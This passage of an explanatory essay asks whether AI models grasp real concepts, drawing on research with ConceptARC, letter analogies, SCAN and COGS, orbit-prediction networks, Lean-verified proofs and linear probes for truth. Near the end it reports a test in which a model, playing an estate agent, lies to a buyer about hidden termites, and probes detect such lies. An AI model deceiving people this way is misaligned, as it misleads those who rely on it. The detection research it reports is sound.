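The size of this gap is uncertain. For about 19% of people's right answers, the researchers could not classify the rule because it was missing or unclear. If all of those answers came from unintended rules, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, whereas the models received digits, which have an order that colours lack. A person given only the digits might also notice that one number was the second smallest, but nobody has tested this. The stated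 rule may also differ from the one that produced the answer, though in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid followed from the stated rule.

With pictures, the models had the opposite problem. Even with software tools to help it analyse the images, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini solved 6% and stated the intended rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Judging them only by their answers would suggest that they lacked concepts they could put into words.

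The models also did not always give the same kind of rule when they saw the same puzzle again. In a smaller experiment without tools, the researchers gave each model 48 puzzles three times, and the rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. So Claude's odd rule for the middle colour is better evidence of how it approached one puzzle on one occasion than of what it takes "middle" to mean.

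A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it to further grids. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles of this kind, and produced 1,600 of them with ten test grids each. The best openly available model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. Every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

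A model that either knew a puzzle's rule and applied it without mistakes, or got every grid wrong, would have solved all ten grids in 63% of the puzzles. If its mistakes had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have done so in only $0.63^{10} \approx 1\%$. The actual result was between these two. In many puzzles, the models solved some grids but not others. They may have had a rule that was nearly right, or had the right rule but made a mistake in applying it, since a single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scored lowest on counting (33%) and highest on finding the centre (83%). Counting objects in a grid written as rows of digits is laborious, which suggests that mistakes in applying the rule account for part of the failure.

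### Familiar problems in an unfamiliar alphabet

Another kind of test, which researchers call a counterfactual task, keeps a familiar problem but changes a fact on which it normally depends. The best-known dispute about these tasks concerns letter puzzles. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

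Text on the internet is full of alphabetical sequences, so GPT-3 might have been continuing familiar strings. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore used a shuffled alphabet and included some puzzles that moved two letters along instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between 2 and 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people. The solver could always see the new alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people did well with every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply. On harder puzzles, people and models both did badly, even with the ordinary alphabet, so those results don't show whether the models were relying on familiar strings.

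Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles also test counting. To move along a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to find a letter's place in a list, and language models of the time were bad at that. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to solve the same puzzles, its scores rose to about the level of people's. In one puzzle, the alphabet began *x y l k w b f z t*, and the example changed *q a h v* to *q a h m*. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions, found that the last letter had moved forward two places, and correctly changed *k w b f* to *k w b t*.

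Lewis and Mitchell had partly anticipated this reply by asking the models to name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. The models were usually right, and many of the simple puzzles require only that skill. Still, the experiment with code is good evidence on the question of concepts, because nobody told GPT-4 that positions mattered. It used code only to find the positions and decided on its own to compare them, which is the abstract part of the puzzle. On this evidence, GPT-4 could identify the right relation but could not reliably apply it without help.

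Webb and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers. Suppose *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also gives this result. Of GPT-4's 50 errors with code, 23 came from an alternative rule that also fitted the example, as did 39% of the errors made by people in Lewis and Mitchell's study. The scoring counts all of these as failures of analogy, which seems too strict.

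By late 2026 the best models had surpassed the human scores. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) used 1,200 of these puzzles with one shuffled alphabet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Moves of one letter | Moves of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
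| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People, from the earlier study | – | 51.5 |

GPT-5.4's scores are hard to explain as the continuation of familiar strings. This shuffled alphabet is no longer new, though, because the puzzles come from Webb and colleagues' set, which has been online for years. That was also true for GLM-5.3, which got fewer than a third of the harder puzzles right, so exposure alone is not enough to solve them.

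The low scores also need careful interpretation. Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% right when it had to repair a sequence that had one wrong letter and moved in steps of two. GPT-4 with code had got all ten of its puzzles of this type wrong, but each answer followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only exact matches with the answer key, so some of Qwen's answers that they marked wrong may also have followed a valid rule.

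### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can also fail because it is unreliable, without following any wrong rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

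The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required a model to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries, the same five passed 86% of the groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 92%. The weakest models' scores fell far more, and one passed only 19% of the groups.

The fall from 97% to 86% sounds like proof that the models had not really grasped the questions, but some of it is simple arithmetic. If passing a group takes four right answers to each of four questions, and a solver is right 97% of the time with errors that fall at random, it will pass

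$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the groups. The best models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain groups. A person who counted mugs correctly 99% of the time would pass $0.99^{16} \approx 85\%$, about the same as these models, and nobody would conclude that such a person had no concept of a mug.

Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. This agrees with the results for ConceptARC, where models could state a rule and still misread the grid. The scores do not represent easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to design out-of-distribution tests that are hard for current models. Selecting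 for difficulty is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but published tests therefore contain more failures than a random sample of altered questions would.

### People's shortcuts and untested cues

People use shortcuts too. A pupil who memorises a history book may do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who tries to understand it, but then do badly on an essay exam. Some mistakes people make in everyday reasoning are also systematic. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment in which 70 people answered questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali, who was facing the city and then turned right. When the researchers repeated the questions that a person had got wrong, the second answers were moderately consistent with the first. A systematic mistake therefore doesn't necessarily distinguish a model from people, and researchers need to give the altered questions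 to both.

Researchers also need to check the answer key. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people agreed with the official answers to nine tests only 69.7% of the time on average. If a model's answer is marked wrong but many people would also give it, the key may be wrong. This matters more for categories whose members people dispute than for HANS or the shuffled alphabets, where the intended answers follow from grammar or a stated order.

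Geirhos and colleagues, adapting a rule from animal psychology, propose that we never credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut adequately explains its behaviour. The rule is useful only when someone can name the shortcut and test for it. McCoy and his colleagues could do so for BERT. The obvious candidate for a shortcut behind GPT-5.4's success with the shuffled alphabet is memory of published puzzles, and we could test for that with a new alphabet.

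Passing such a test shows less than failing it, because a pass rules out only the cues that the researchers varied. A model that copes with a new alphabet may still change its answer to a moral question when someone rewords the question. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, so they would have passed any test that rearranged the walls but used the same paint.

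## New combinations and underlying laws

Someone who knows the words "jump" and "twice" can carry out "jump twice" the first time they hear it. A system that has memorized whole commands, or relies on similarity to earlier ones, may handle "walk twice" and "run twice" but fail on "jump twice". Both could score equally well on familiar commands, so testing new combinations distinguishes them better than measuring accuracy on familiar ones. Such tests put the generality constraint into practice. Researchers also don't have to guess which cue a network relies on, because any method that depends on having seen the whole phrase will fail.

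### A small language of commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a test of this kind called SCAN. It has 13 words, and each command translates into a sequence drawn from six possible actions. In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "after" means that the second half comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over, which gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice to face backwards and then jumping, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. The right answer is the walking sequence followed by the jumping sequence, eleven actions in all.

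A few word meanings go a long way. Walk, look, run and jump each come in seven forms (alone, or with left, right, opposite left, opposite right, around left or around right), and "turn" comes in six, which makes 34 phrases. Each phrase can stand as it is or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102, and "and" or "after" can join any two of these. The total is

$$102 + 2 \times 102^2 = 20{,}910$$

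commands. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, then the usual design for translation. The table gives the best score on each test.

| What the network had to do | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| Carry out a random fifth of the commands after training on the rest | 99.8 |
| Produce longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8 |
| Combine "turn left" after training on it only by itself | 90.3 |
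| Combine "jump" after training on it only by itself | 1.2 |

In the last test, the network had practised "jump" thousands of times and trained on every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". "Turn left" was easier because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left".

Even the success with "turn left" was patchy. In a typical run, one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its mistakes were on commands that joined something to "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It is hard to state a rule, right or wrong, that would produce this pattern, so it looks more like a complex.

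The "jump" test may be unfair, as Lake and Baroni recognized, because a network trained on "jump" only by itself has little evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". When they added 8 combinations with "jump" to the training data, one network got 38% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88%. The network could learn to combine the word, but only gradually, whereas someone with a rule for "twice" would need no examples of "jump twice". Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were still unsystematic.

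Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) moved the test to English sentences, which a network had to turn into logical formulas. In one part, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. The three networks tested scored 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence but only 16 to 35% on new combinations. New structures were harder than new words in familiar structures, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that handling the new words only requires filling in fixed templates.

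Some of the failures came from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affected the scores. A network might work out who did what to whom and still be marked wrong for how it wrote the answer, as happened with grid sizes in ConceptARC.

### Training a network to combine

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported that a standard network could use a new word in combinations straight away. They first tested 25 people on invented instructions. For example, "dax" stood for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, so anyone who learned that "zup" was a yellow circle could work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles. People's answers followed the rules about 81% of the time.

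The network was an ordinary transformer, but its training was unusual. It went through a long series of short episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode $e$ the network received some worked examples $S_e$ and a new instruction $x$, and training adjusted its weights $\theta$ to make the right answer $y$ more probable:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_e\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x, S_e)\right].$$

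"Dax" might mean a colour in one episode and "repeat three times" in the next, so memorizing its meaning was useless. The network had to learn how to infer meanings from a few examples and combine them. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

The network did about as well as the people. Lake and Baroni compared seven models and found that only this one was both as systematic and as flexible as people. In New York University's announcement, Devitt reports that both the network and the people outperformed GPT-4, then the leading language model. The network's human-like mistakes are less striking than its human-like right answers, because the training answers included some typical human errors.

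The network still failed when a test required longer answers or new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it could not handle kinds of episodes it had not practised or produce output symbols it had not trained with. They had not tried it on the full complexity of a natural language. Even so, the result refutes the claim that standard networks cannot combine concepts systematically. But the training episodes limited the skill, whereas a person who understands "and" can use it to join sentences of any length.

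### How much training has to cover

Developers of commercial language models rely mainly on larger networks and more data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether that is enough for networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They trained standard networks on families of tasks built from shared parts and tested them on combinations they had held back. With more data and larger networks, the networks handled the new combinations correctly however the tasks were encoded, as long as the training tasks sufficiently covered the space of possible tasks. They also note that even the most capable models still fail often enough to raise doubts about whether they generalize in this way.

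Other experiments suggest that variety matters more than quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the two separately for image networks and found that more data helped only if it contained a wider variety of concepts and combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, it trained on 60 of 180 commands and succeeded on 85% of the rest. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it trained on 16 of 48 and succeeded on only 29% of the rest.

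Needing such coverage does not by itself show that a system lacks real concepts, because it concerns how a learner acquires a concept. Children also hear "two" with many nouns before they use it freely. A better test is whether the learner can then use a new word after seeing only a definition or a single example. The meta-learning network passed that test for the kinds of combination it had practised. Redhardt's result is weaker evidence here because the held-back tasks recombined parts that training had already covered well.

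### From orbits to forces

A new kind of task can also test whether a network has a real concept. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation gave the same predictions, but it also explained the orbits and applied to other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler's method or Newton's law.

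They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It did this extremely well. For solar systems that were new to it, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays put. The researchers then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

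$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

For our own solar system, the researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

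The formulas suggest that no simple law fits the network's predictions. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for that, because the program always returns a formula.

### What the network treats as the same

Forces are only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test, the inductive-bias probe. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers take 100 sequences and label each one 0 or 1 at random, except that sequences leading to the same board share a label. They train the network briefly on these labels, then have it label other sequences. If the network relies on the board position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same position.

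Let $\phi(x)$ be the board that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label the network gives after training on the set $D$. Over 100 such sets, the probe estimates

$$P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Both matter, because a network that labelled everything 0 would do perfectly on the first. After rescaling, a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. A transformer whose top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. It also separated two boards less well when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). It seems to have grouped positions partly by which moves could come next, which is all that predicting moves requires. The effect is close to that of a pseudoconcept, because this grouping works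 as well as the full board until a task depends on the rest of the board.

For the planets, the researchers used random linear functions of the masses, positions and velocities in place of the 0s and 1s. The network's predictions were often similar for orbits in very different states and different for orbits in similar states.

However, the probe may understate what a network has learned. The same Othello transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 without training on games, so training barely changed the first score and considerably lowered the second. But training also raised the network's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more pieces on the board. That judgement depends on the board, so the network must have learned something useful about it. A hundred arbitrary labels may be too few to reveal it.

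### Objections to the orbit experiment

The orbits contain almost no information about one of the quantities in the law. If $m$ is a planet's mass and $M$ the sun's, then

$$m\,a = G\,\frac{mM}{r^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = G\,\frac{M}{r^2},$$

so the planet's own mass cancels out, and a heavy planet follows the same path as a light one. Not even Newton could have calculated the force on a planet from its path alone. The researchers largely met this objection. In the test with formulas, they included two true forces from each new orbit, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and that network did no better.

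Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which intervals lie next to each other. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have represented a force that depends on them.

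They trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, adding random noise to keep errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100, their internal activity matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it was the other way round. The networks that received 100 positions also predicted better.

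The success with two positions is less impressive than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

The network receives the first two terms, so to predict the next position it has to work out the acceleration $\vec a_t$, which amounts to the force. The researchers had therefore nearly made force the answer. They also looked for it with linear probes, which is a weaker test than testing whether the network can use it in a new task. Their result with 100 positions seems more important. The ellipse is a good concept, and Kepler used it, so a network that finds it has missed Newton's law but does not have a pseudoconcept.

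o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can recite Newton's law of gravitation, which they learned from text, but they did not recognize a case of it in a small trial by Vafa and colleagues. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labeled as "outcomes", and had to predict the missing outcomes. In the published example, the planet is at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ when the outcome is $2.908 \times 10^{-5}$. The squared distance from the sun is about 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. The next known outcome gives the same product, as an inverse-square law requires, so each missing outcome is 0.0212 divided by the squared distance. Most of the models' predictions were poor. However, the models were not told that the outcomes were forces, the trial did not test people on the same problem, and the models are from 2025.

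Systems that act can also succeed without a good model of what they act on. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested networks that learn to predict the results of their actions in simple simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some controlled the pole well from camera images even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. One of these systems performed much worse when the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and let it plan with its predictions alone.

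### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics provides much better evidence that AI systems can use concepts. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. It is a formal proof, written in 17 million lines of the language Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) used an independent program to check all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the results depend on, and it found no errors.

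The slides *Lean* illustrate the checking with a proof that 3 is odd. They define a number $n$ as odd if there is a whole number $k$ such that $n = 2k + 1$, so the proof supplies $k = 1$. If it supplied $k = 2$ instead, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, would reject it because $2 \times 2 + 1$ is 5. How odd 3 looks and how often people call it odd don't affect the result. Every later theorem about odd numbers has to use the same definition, so a proof that gradually shifted the meaning of a term, as a chained complex does, would fail.

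Vygotsky expected scientific concepts to involve using defined terms as part of a system, though he feared that pupils would only repeat the words. A new proof of a famous conjecture cannot be a repetition, and finding one requires seeing which of thousands of defined ideas are relevant to one another. The orbit network received only positions, with no definitions or explanations, so its failure is weak evidence about what a system trained on textbooks can do.

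The checker deserves some of the credit. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one declaration out of every thousand. Without a checker, the chance of getting all of them right would be

$$0.999^{1{,}484{,}729} \approx e^{-1485},$$

which is practically zero. With a checker, the model can redo each rejected declaration and would need only about 1,500 extra attempts. Even a model that was wrong half the time would need only twice as many attempts as there are declarations. The finished proof is equally correct in each case, so it doesn't reveal how often the model misused a term along the way. Of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, three without Lean code had to be retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

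Still, a checker can only accept or reject what it receives, and there are far too many possible theorems to find a proof like this one by trial and error. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the choice of direction was partly his. Record-keeping outside the network also helps. When Claude agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, Anthropic had them post each of 29,511 theorems to a shared graph of their dependencies. Human mathematicians keep notes too, and nobody concludes from this that they lack the concepts.

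### Who checks the definitions?

Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but the definitions may not mean what people think. The post on Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed. The statement is that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

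Experts in number theory had already carefully vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that Claude's theorem matches it exactly. The definitions for another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, are in an AI-generated library. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and the writer on Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem could be proved, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), nevertheless opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions.

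Words like "harmful" lack both safeguards. Someone could write in Lean that an act is harmful if it leaves a person physically injured, and an AI system could then prove many theorems about harmful acts. The theorems would all be correct, even though the definition counts surgery as harmful and leaves out blackmail. No expert could certify a better definition the way number theorists certified theirs, because people disagree about which cases it should cover. There is also no well-established theorem about harm that would become false if the definition were slightly wrong.

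Some of the skill may carry over to judgements about harm. A model that can keep track of a million definitions should be good at detecting when two of its judgements conflict, or when a proposed rule has an absurd consequence. But it would also need to choose which judgement to give up, and it can learn that only from people's examples and ratings, which are far less consistent than Lean's kernel.

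## Reading categories from a model's internal activity

Most of the tests described so far examine only a network's output. In the Othello and orbit experiments, researchers also used probes to look inside the network for a representation of a board or an ellipse. Researchers use probes to test whether a language model has categories such as truth and harm, too.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect sentences and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They run the sentences through the model and record its activations $h$ at one layer, usually at the final token. A language model processes text from left to right, so only there can its activity reflect the whole sentence. Then they train the probe

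$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to "true". Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the threshold $b$ and leaves the model alone. Suppose $h$ had only two numbers and training ended with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0$. A sentence with activations $(1.5, 0.5)$ would get $z = 2.5$ and a probability of 92%, and one with $(-1, 1)$ would get $z = -3$ and 5%.

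If the probe is accurate, the labels can be extracted from the activations, but the model itself may not draw the distinction, because the probe does some learning of its own. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has 4,096 activations at each point. With that many, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on up to 4,097 sentences, even labels assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore score probes on sentences they kept out of training, but a probe can still gain accuracy there by memorizing which words went with which labels, since the same words come up again.

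Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can simply memorize. Their real task was to identify parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

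$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because this second probe can learn almost any set of tags, its high accuracy on parts of speech is little evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there (31.4).

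*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. Controls can also test whether a probe relies on one particular cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the controls in all 50 cases.

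High selectivity is evidence that a probe hasn't just memorized its labels, but the probe may still rely on a shortcut. On the training blocks where every mur is a triangle, a probe that detects triangles would score 100% on the real labels and perhaps 50% on random ones, so it would be highly selective and still have the wrong category. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is therefore too generous when it interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

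### Probes for truth

Researchers have probed for truth more thoroughly than for any other category. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a topic it had not been trained on, and it usually did well, which suggested that the model had a general representation of truth.

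In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger model and tested them on statements negated with "not". At one layer, a probe trained on the other topics classified 82% of the scientific facts correctly, but only 37% of their negations. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negations, so this one wasn't consistently ignoring the word. They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 57%.

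They also tried a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. The probe receives a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and training minimizes

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if one statement is true and the other false. The second penalizes giving 0.5 to both. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also satisfies both terms perfectly. At one layer, the trained probe had learned to detect negation. It gave ordinary statements 0.99 on average and negated ones 0.01, and its accuracy was 57%.

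Levinstein and Herrmann think better data will not entirely solve the problem. Researchers can label a sentence only if they know whether it is true, and they tend to choose sentences that nobody disputes. On such sentences, a probe for "true" gives the same answers as a probe for "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". The original data labeled as true the statement that humans have five senses, which is a common belief but not strictly correct. A probe for common belief would have scored better on that statement than a probe for truth.

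This ambiguity makes pseudoconcepts hard to detect, and it would be worse for "harmful" or "fair". With truth, researchers can at least look for facts that most people get wrong, but they cannot easily find cases where everyone is wrong about what is fair and still trust their own labels.

### A direction for truth and a direction for matching

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, offered a more hopeful picture. Larger models seemed to have a more abstract representation of truth, which applied across topics and sentence structures. Probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements could also handle both kinds on new topics. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on ordinary statements could not. They found that the activations for a statement are roughly

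$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for ordinary statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in the same way for both kinds of statement, while the separation along $t_P$ reverses when a statement is negated.

The product $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. It is $-1$ for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So $t_P$ may represent whether the city is in the country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it.

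A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns a direction close to $t_G + t_P$, since the two are indistinguishable there. Applied to a negated statement, it gives a score, relative to the topic's average, of

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot \tau(t_G - t_P) = \tau\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big).$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe still works. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if $t_P$ is longer, it classifies true statements as false and false ones as true.

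Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations at different depths of a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. As the formula predicts, probes trained on ordinary statements classified negated ones backwards in the early layers and correctly in later layers. The early result may be an intermediate step rather than a shortcut. A person evaluating "Paris is not in Australia" could sensibly first ask whether Paris and Australia go together and then take account of "not". The model seems to do roughly this, and the early probes went wrong because they treated the intermediate result as the final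 one.

When trained on both kinds of statement, Bürger and colleagues' method correctly classified 94% of statements on new topics, but only 75% of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also tested it on lies the model produced itself. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent who badly needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. The method correctly classified 95% of 104 clear lies and honest replies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. The test was small, and one researcher sorted all the replies.

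Two other studies complicate the idea of a single scale from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they were not exact opposites. This may be because the models also distinguish statements they cannot classify as either. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that probes often changed their classification of a sentence when the researchers added irrelevant context.

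### Does one probe work for every kind of truth?

The later studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false item higher.

Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder to evaluate. A typical statement was that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes for such statements and for arithmetic succeeded only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts did not transfer well to them. The models had between 2 and 9 billion weights and may not have computed whether a statement was true by the end of the sentence. If so, a probe had no answer to detect, and these results do not necessarily show a gap in the models' concept of truth.

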